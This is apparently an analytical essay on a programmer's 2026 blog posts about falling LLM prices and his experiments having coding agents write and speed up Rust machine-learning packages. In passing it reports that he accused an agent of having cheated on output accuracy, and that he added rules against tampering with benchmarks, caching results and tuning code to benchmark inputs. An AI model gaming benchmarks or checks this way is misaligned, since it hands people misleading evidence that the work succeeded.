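The 80% in his title refers to a single cut on 30 July, when OpenAI reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's input price from $1 to $0.20. Woolf wrote that the companies did not appear to have sacrificed quality to cut prices, although in the same post he called GPT-6 Sol a dud. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week.

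Woolf probably overstates the savings from Fable 5.1's cheaper cache. He says cached tokens make up 96% to 99% of the tokens used when agents write code, and concludes that the cheaper cache makes the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. That follows only if cached tokens also make up nearly all of the cost, which is unlikely because an output token on Fable 5 cost 50 times as much as a cached one.

In the Hy3 post, Woolf found that 98% of tokens were input and 2% were output. At that ratio, if 95% of the input is cached, a million tokens on Fable 5 cost about $2.42, made up of $0.93 for cached input, $0.49 for new input and $1.00 for output. On Fable 5.1 they cost about $1.72, or 29% less.

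Woolf thought it reasonable to assume that prices fell because OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to each other and cheap rivals were pressing both. Programmers can switch models by changing a setting, and he found the models hard to tell apart except by feel. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. That shows how closely they compete on timing, though neither could have built a model that day in response to the other.

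The pressure from China is easier to document. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) described the July cut as part of OpenAI's competition with cheaper Chinese companies for customers worried about their bills. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* compared Luna's new prices with those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Luna was cheaper for input ($0.20 against $0.435) but more expensive for output ($1.20 against $0.87). Woolf pointed out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

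The companies cited efficiency gains. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 needed less computing power than Opus 5 and that its price reflected this. *The Frontier AI Price Wars Continue*, an investor's newsletter from Contrary Research, reports that OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with rewriting some of the low-level code that runs its models. This lowered serving costs by 20% and made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if those gains are separate, they reduce costs by only about 30% in total. The rest of Luna's 80% price cut must have come from other savings or from OpenAI's profit margin, so Woolf was right to look for another cause.

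Woolf also cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many LLMs, where the average cost per token had dropped to 43.3% of its April level. Price cuts explain only part of the drop. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the finance company Ramp, told Fortune (2026) that customers were also moving to cheaper and simpler models, which lowers the average even when no prices change. Total spending through Vercel still rose. Woolf attributed this to models improving faster than they were getting cheaper, so people found more uses for them.

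Prices have fallen again since his October post. Willison reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. He also reports that the price for cached tokens dropped from $1 to $0.40.

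## His tests of coding agents in 2026

Woolf dropped most of his objections to coding agents over about three months, starting with the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A coding agent can read and edit a project's files, and when its code fails, it reads the error message and tries again without waiting for a person.

Before Woolf tested Claude Opus 4.5, several LLMs had usefully tidied the code of gemimg, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written long-winded notebooks when he tried it on data analysis. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 a few days before Thanksgiving, and Woolf suspected the company had chosen the date to draw less attention to a disappointing model. He had no plans that week, so he tested it. He described the results in a February 2026 post that starts with a script for collecting YouTube data and ends with a plan to rebuild one of the main libraries in his profession.

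### Standing rules and a YouTube scraper

Woolf first had Opus write an AGENTS.md file, a list of standing rules that an agent reads before it works on a project. For Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, the file is named CLAUDE.md. Most of his rules cover how to write the code, not what to build. He banned emoji and comments that only restate the code. He also required polars instead of pandas, two libraries that models had confused in 2025. He added a rule whenever an agent did something he disliked.

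Anthropic's guide for beginners suggested short, open-ended requests. Woolf ignored this advice because an agent can't guess requirements that the user hasn't written down. He wrote each long prompt in its own file, told the agent to carry it out and reviewed the result by hand. He then saved the new code with a note of which prompt had produced it.

For the first test, Woolf picked a job he knew well enough to judge. In 2021 he had written a script that collected data on a YouTube channel's videos, but he didn't think it was very good. He asked Opus for a more robust one that would store the data in a database, and told it which web library to use and which columns to include. The new script worked on the first try and collected up to 20,000 videos, the most that YouTube allows. It also printed his secret API key on the screen, because YouTube encourages programmers to put the key in the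 web address and the script logged the addresses. Opus then built a small website that showed the channel's top videos for each month.

Woolf came to believe that Opus 4.5 and its successors were "an order of magnitude better" than coding models released just months before, but he didn't measure this. He had also changed both the model and his setup, since he only looked into AGENTS.md files after his bad experience with Sonnet 4.5. He wrote that the file might be the main difference between people who get good results from agents and people who don't. The stronger evidence that the model mattered comes from a task he had given LLMs for years.

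### Packages in Rust

The task was to write a Rust program that draws word clouds, pictures in which a text's most frequent words appear largest. Rust is a programming language known for speed, and its compiler rejects code that could cause certain memory errors. LLMs have much less Rust than Python to learn from, and every earlier model had produced code too incomplete to work, even with further prompting from Woolf.

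He started Opus on a simpler project, icon-to-image, which draws a symbol from an icon font at any size. He had done this in 2021 with an awkward combination of Python packages. His prompt listed about a dozen requirements, including transparent backgrounds, smooth edges and a connection to Python through PyO3, which lets Python programs call Rust code. Opus met all of them in one attempt, but at large sizes the curves had visible straight segments. Woolf had caused this by insisting on a text renderer he remembered as the fastest, which gets its speed by simplifying curves. Opus looked up the problem and switched to another renderer. After about ten prompts, he had a package that was roughly ten times as fast as his old one and produced better-looking icons.

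Woolf next had Opus build a replacement for stylecloud, a Python package he released in 2019 that arranges word clouds in the shape of an icon. Stylecloud was slow, and he couldn't add features such as words at any angle because it relied on other people's drawing code. The replacement, written from scratch, also runs in a web browser. By February it had all the features he wanted, but he hadn't released it because he thought the design needed more polish.

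Woolf released miditui, a program for composing and playing music in a terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands. Opus could not see the terminal, so it could not check its own interface, and the program had many bugs. For example, clicks landed in the wrong place after a user scrolled. Woolf found the bugs by hand, as he had in his years of quality assurance work, and Opus fixed them easily from his descriptions and occasional screenshots. He doubted that he would have avoided the same bugs if he had written the program himself.

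ballin, another terminal program, simulates bouncing balls. It draws them with Braille characters, which pack several dots into the space of one letter. Woolf expected it to manage a few hundred balls and it handled more than 10,000. But when Opus upgraded the physics engine that ballin depends on, a package called rapier, the program began to crash. The errors led back to rapier. To report a fault like this, a programmer normally writes the shortest program that reproduces it, and Woolf couldn't, because he had only ever worked on the code through the agent. He also couldn't tell whether rapier was broken or Opus was misusing its new version. He went back to the previous one.

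In May 2025 he had written that he could stand by code only if he fully understood it. He evidently dropped that standard for packages like these. He relied on tests and on clippy, a program that checks Rust code for common faults, and said he saw no obvious signs of bad Rust, though he couldn't vouch for it as an expert would. This hardly matters for a toy like ballin, but it matters more for the machine-learning code he tried next.

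### Speed as a target

Woolf's January 2025 experiment had shown that a chatbot could speed up Python code if he kept asking it for better code. He now wanted an agent to speed up Rust code by itself. The agent would measure its progress with criterion, a package that runs benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing programs, here by how long they take to run) and calculates whether a difference is larger than random noise.

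Woolf (2026) described an early failed attempt in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*. He told Opus 4.5 to continue until the code was as fast as possible, but it adjusted a few settings, gained little speed and stopped. Woolf then told it to time the existing code before changing anything, and to make every benchmark at least 1.2 times as fast. He forbade it to tamper with the benchmarks or use "unsafe" Rust, which bypasses some of the compiler's memory checks. With this pass-or-fail target, the agent reached 1.2x and kept going.

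By February he had a longer routine for machine-learning algorithms. He gave the agent these instructions in order:

1. Write the package to a list of requirements, then create benchmarks with realistic amounts of data.
2. Clean up the code and look for further optimisations.
3. Find weaknesses in extreme cases and estimate how much each fix would help.
4. Use those findings to cut every benchmark to 60% of its running time or less. Repeat until the times stop improving, and don't fit the code to the benchmark's own inputs.
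5. Tune the code to the data and to the processor's parallel threads, with the same 60% target.
6. Connect the package to Python.
7. Compare its speed with that of an existing Python package.
8. Bring its output closer to that of a trusted implementation. Woolf introduced this step by accusing the agent of having cheated.

He describes the 60% target as "1.4x faster", which is wrong. A speedup is the old running time divided by the new one:

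speedup = t_old / t_new = 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67

A program that is 1.4 times as fast still takes 71% of the original time. If his prompts contained both numbers, an agent could have met one target and missed the other.

Partly as a joke, he then tried passing the same code from one company's model to another's. OpenAI's Codex first had to cut the running time to 60% of the original, and Opus then had to cut the running time of Codex's version by another 40%. In a third pass, Opus reduced the differences from a trusted implementation without slowing any benchmark by more than 5%. If each model only just met its target, the final running time would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.05, or about 38% of the original, a 2.6x speedup. Woolf reports that Codex often achieved a speedup of 1.5x to 2x and that Opus then gained more than Codex had, for a total of 6x on both icon-to-image and the word-cloud package.

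Woolf doesn't report a run in which one model did both rounds, or one in which Opus went first. The second model's gains may therefore come from the extra round rather than from any difference between Codex and Opus.

### The February results

Woolf tried the routine on three algorithms data scientists use heavily. UMAP turns long lists of numbers, such as text embeddings, into points on a flat map and keeps similar items close together. HDBSCAN finds clusters in data. Gradient-boosted trees make predictions from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. The fourth package in the table, nndex, finds the stored embeddings most similar to a given one, with the same multiplication Woolf had used to compare films.

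| Agent-written package | Compared with | Woolf's reported speedup |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | fast-umap (Rust) | 2–10x |
| UMAP | umap (Python) | 9–30x |
| HDBSCAN | hdbscan (Rust) | 23–100x |
| HDBSCAN | hdbscan (Python) | 3–10x |
| Boosted trees | treeboost (Rust) | 1.1–1.5x |
| Boosted trees | xgboost (Python) | 24–42x in training, 1–5x in prediction |
| nndex | numpy (Python), on macOS | 1–5x for single queries, "much faster" for batches |

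Woolf's HDBSCAN was at least 23 times as fast as the Rust package but at most 10 times as fast as the Python one, so the Rust package must be slow. That makes the largest speedup in the table the least impressive, and the range of 3x to 10x is a better guide to what the agents achieved.

The result against treeboost needs more caution because Woolf told Opus 4.6 to make his package win every benchmark. In the first comparison, treeboost had been four times as fast as his package, and by his own account he took offence. Opus 4.6 succeeded, but winning those benchmarks is weak evidence of how the two packages would compare on other data.

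Woolf ran the machine-learning comparisons on the main processor of his own MacBook Pro. He says the results on its graphics chip were even better but gives no figures because he wanted to test more. He also doesn't give the data sizes or model settings behind his ranges. The settings matter for boosted trees because training takes longer with more or deeper trees.

Woolf checked accuracy as well as speed. He writes that the output was close enough to that of established implementations, but doesn't say how close it had to be. For UMAP this is hard to judge from outside, because a dataset has no single correct map. nndex is much easier to judge, since an exact search has a right answer. It returned the same matches as numpy, with practically identical similarity scores.

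nndex is also the package Woolf published so that sceptics could check his claims. Numpy was a tough opponent because it hands its multiplication to BLAS, a family of mathematical libraries that specialists have refined for decades. After a few rounds of optimisation nndex tied with it. Woolf then had Opus connect nndex to BLAS as well, and it pulled ahead, but only on macOS. On Windows and Linux he hadn't yet got BLAS working, and numpy still won.

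This weakens an argument Woolf makes about originality. Critics often say that LLMs only repeat code from GitHub, and he replies that code faster than anything that exists can't be stolen and must be an original approach. The speed does show that the agent didn't simply copy the slower library, but an agent can also beat a library by combining techniques that programmers already know. nndex overtook numpy by adopting the kind of library numpy was already using. For UMAP, Woolf himself had suggested two existing packages, one for linear algebra and one for performing the same operation on many numbers at once. A useful new combination is still an achievement, but his timings can't show whether the agent produced one or a new algorithm.

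Code can also be fast on the benchmark used to tune it but slow on other data. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a regular-expression engine called FRE that performs worse overall than Rust's regex package. Luu still sees value in fitting code to one workload, because running an LLM in a loop costs far less than hiring the rare engineers who could write such code. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, he then tries to optimise FRE for a class of workload.

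Woolf wanted packages that were fast on typical data, so he varied the data sizes and told agents not to tune their code to the inputs. He also noticed two subtler distortions and eventually added rules against them: stored results that make later runs look fast, and benchmarks that run at the same time and compete for the processor. His comparison with a trusted implementation catches wrong answers, but not code that is fast only on the data it was tuned on. To catch such code, he would need timings on data the agents had never seen, and he doesn't mention any in February.

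### rustlearn and the later models

Woolf wanted to put these algorithms into one library, which he gave the "extreme placeholder name" rustlearn. It would be a Rust counterpart to scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. Besides these three algorithms, it would include common ones such as logistic regression and k-means clustering. It would also accept tables directly from pandas and polars and make it easier to save a trained model. He wrote that porting scikit-learn would be arrogant but that he was doing it anyway. He also conceded that other programmers might find a library written by agents too risky to build on.

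As of early December 2026, there is no sign that he has released it. Anyone searching for it will find an older, unrelated machine-learning package, *rustlearn 0.5.0*.

Woolf kept refining the prompt. The version he posted on Hacker News around June 2026, under the username minimaxir, tells the agent that the problem is very difficult and that traditional approaches will fail, and encourages it to invent completely new algorithms. Woolf said this paragraph of the prompt produced further speedups in code he thought had stopped improving. The prompt also forbids importing a similar implementation from another Rust package.

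The first sentence of Woolf's prompt forbids any regressions, but a later one lets the agent lose up to 5% on measures such as accuracy in exchange for speed. The agent measures a new baseline each time Woolf uses the prompt, so the losses could compound. Five runs that each met the minimum speed target and used the full allowance would make the code about 2.5 times as fast (1.2⁵) but leave 77% of the original accuracy (0.95⁵). Woolf's separate check against a trusted implementation should catch a decline that large, if he repeats the check. He wrote that he knew the prompt had flaws, "but if it works it works".

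By September 2026, Woolf was confident that agents could write Rust code that ran significantly faster than the best existing libraries, as long as the user set suitable constraints. He put the cumulative speedup at 2x to 20x, depending on the field, and said that each new generation of models had found optimisations the last one had missed. That range combines the work of several models, so it isn't directly comparable with the February table. He thought careful prompts were still worth writing, because newer models had become better at following detailed requests as well as handling vague ones.

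Two more Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, improved the same code again. Woolf announced this on 27 November 2026 and wrote that he now wanted his benchmarks to take microseconds, not milliseconds.

### Readers' objections and the role of expertise

Willison (2026) called the February post "very much worth your time" and placed it in a growing genre of posts about how coding agents got good in November. After reading it, he asked Claude Code for a Rust word-cloud program and got one. This was a small test, but every LLM Woolf tried before Opus 4.5 had failed at the same task.

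When Woolf made a similar claim about Opus 4.5 on Hacker News, people accused him of clickbait, and some argued that he must be lying because they had had no success with the model themselves. In February he was despondent about this and doubted there was any point in publishing more evidence if people would dismiss the work as "AI slop" without reading it.

One reader made a better objection, that the Rust results were impressive because someone who knew Rust was steering the agent. Woolf, however, described himself as not very proficient in Rust, and said he wouldn't list it as a professional skill even after releasing several packages in it. He had done the beginners' tutorial around 2020, found little to help him progress beyond it and decided to wait. He did learn a good deal by watching the agents' decisions.

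The objection is right about expertise in general. Woolf had already built the icon and word-cloud tools in Python, had used UMAP at work and had spent five years finding bugs for a living. He knew what each program should do and could tell when it didn't. He himself concludes that agents work best for someone with approximate knowledge of many things and enough knowledge of the field to know what should and shouldn't work. Ronacher (2026), a long-time Rust programmer, takes a similar view in *Fast and Hard Code*, writing that people now ship Rust without having learned it and that an agent can find optimisation tricks for them, "though knowledge greatly helps".

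Programming experience isn't enough if the person doesn't write down what they want. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, had an agent rewrite a chat program in Rust and other languages and didn't read the code. In *I'm sorry, but you still have to think*, Sarnacki (2026) found that the Rust version had dropped a security token to make caching easier and had moved its notification queue into the program's own memory, while the Elixir version stayed much closer to the original. Sarnacki argues that a vague prompt leaves choices like these to chance, so the speeds of the two versions are a poor basis for comparing the languages.

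Woolf's long lists of requirements are a sensible defence against this, but they only cover what he thinks to specify. In the YouTube test he forgot to say that the script shouldn't print his API key. He could spot the mistake because he reads Python fluently and the key was on the screen. A similar mistake deep in a Rust library would be harder for him to find.

His enthusiasm has been limited to programming. By February, the usage limits on his subscriptions had led him to make a habit of coding for fun for an hour a day, and he expected to use agents more for programs that benefit from this kind of optimisation. He still didn't use LLMs for writing, and he had made his prose more sardonic so that readers would be less likely to accuse him of it.
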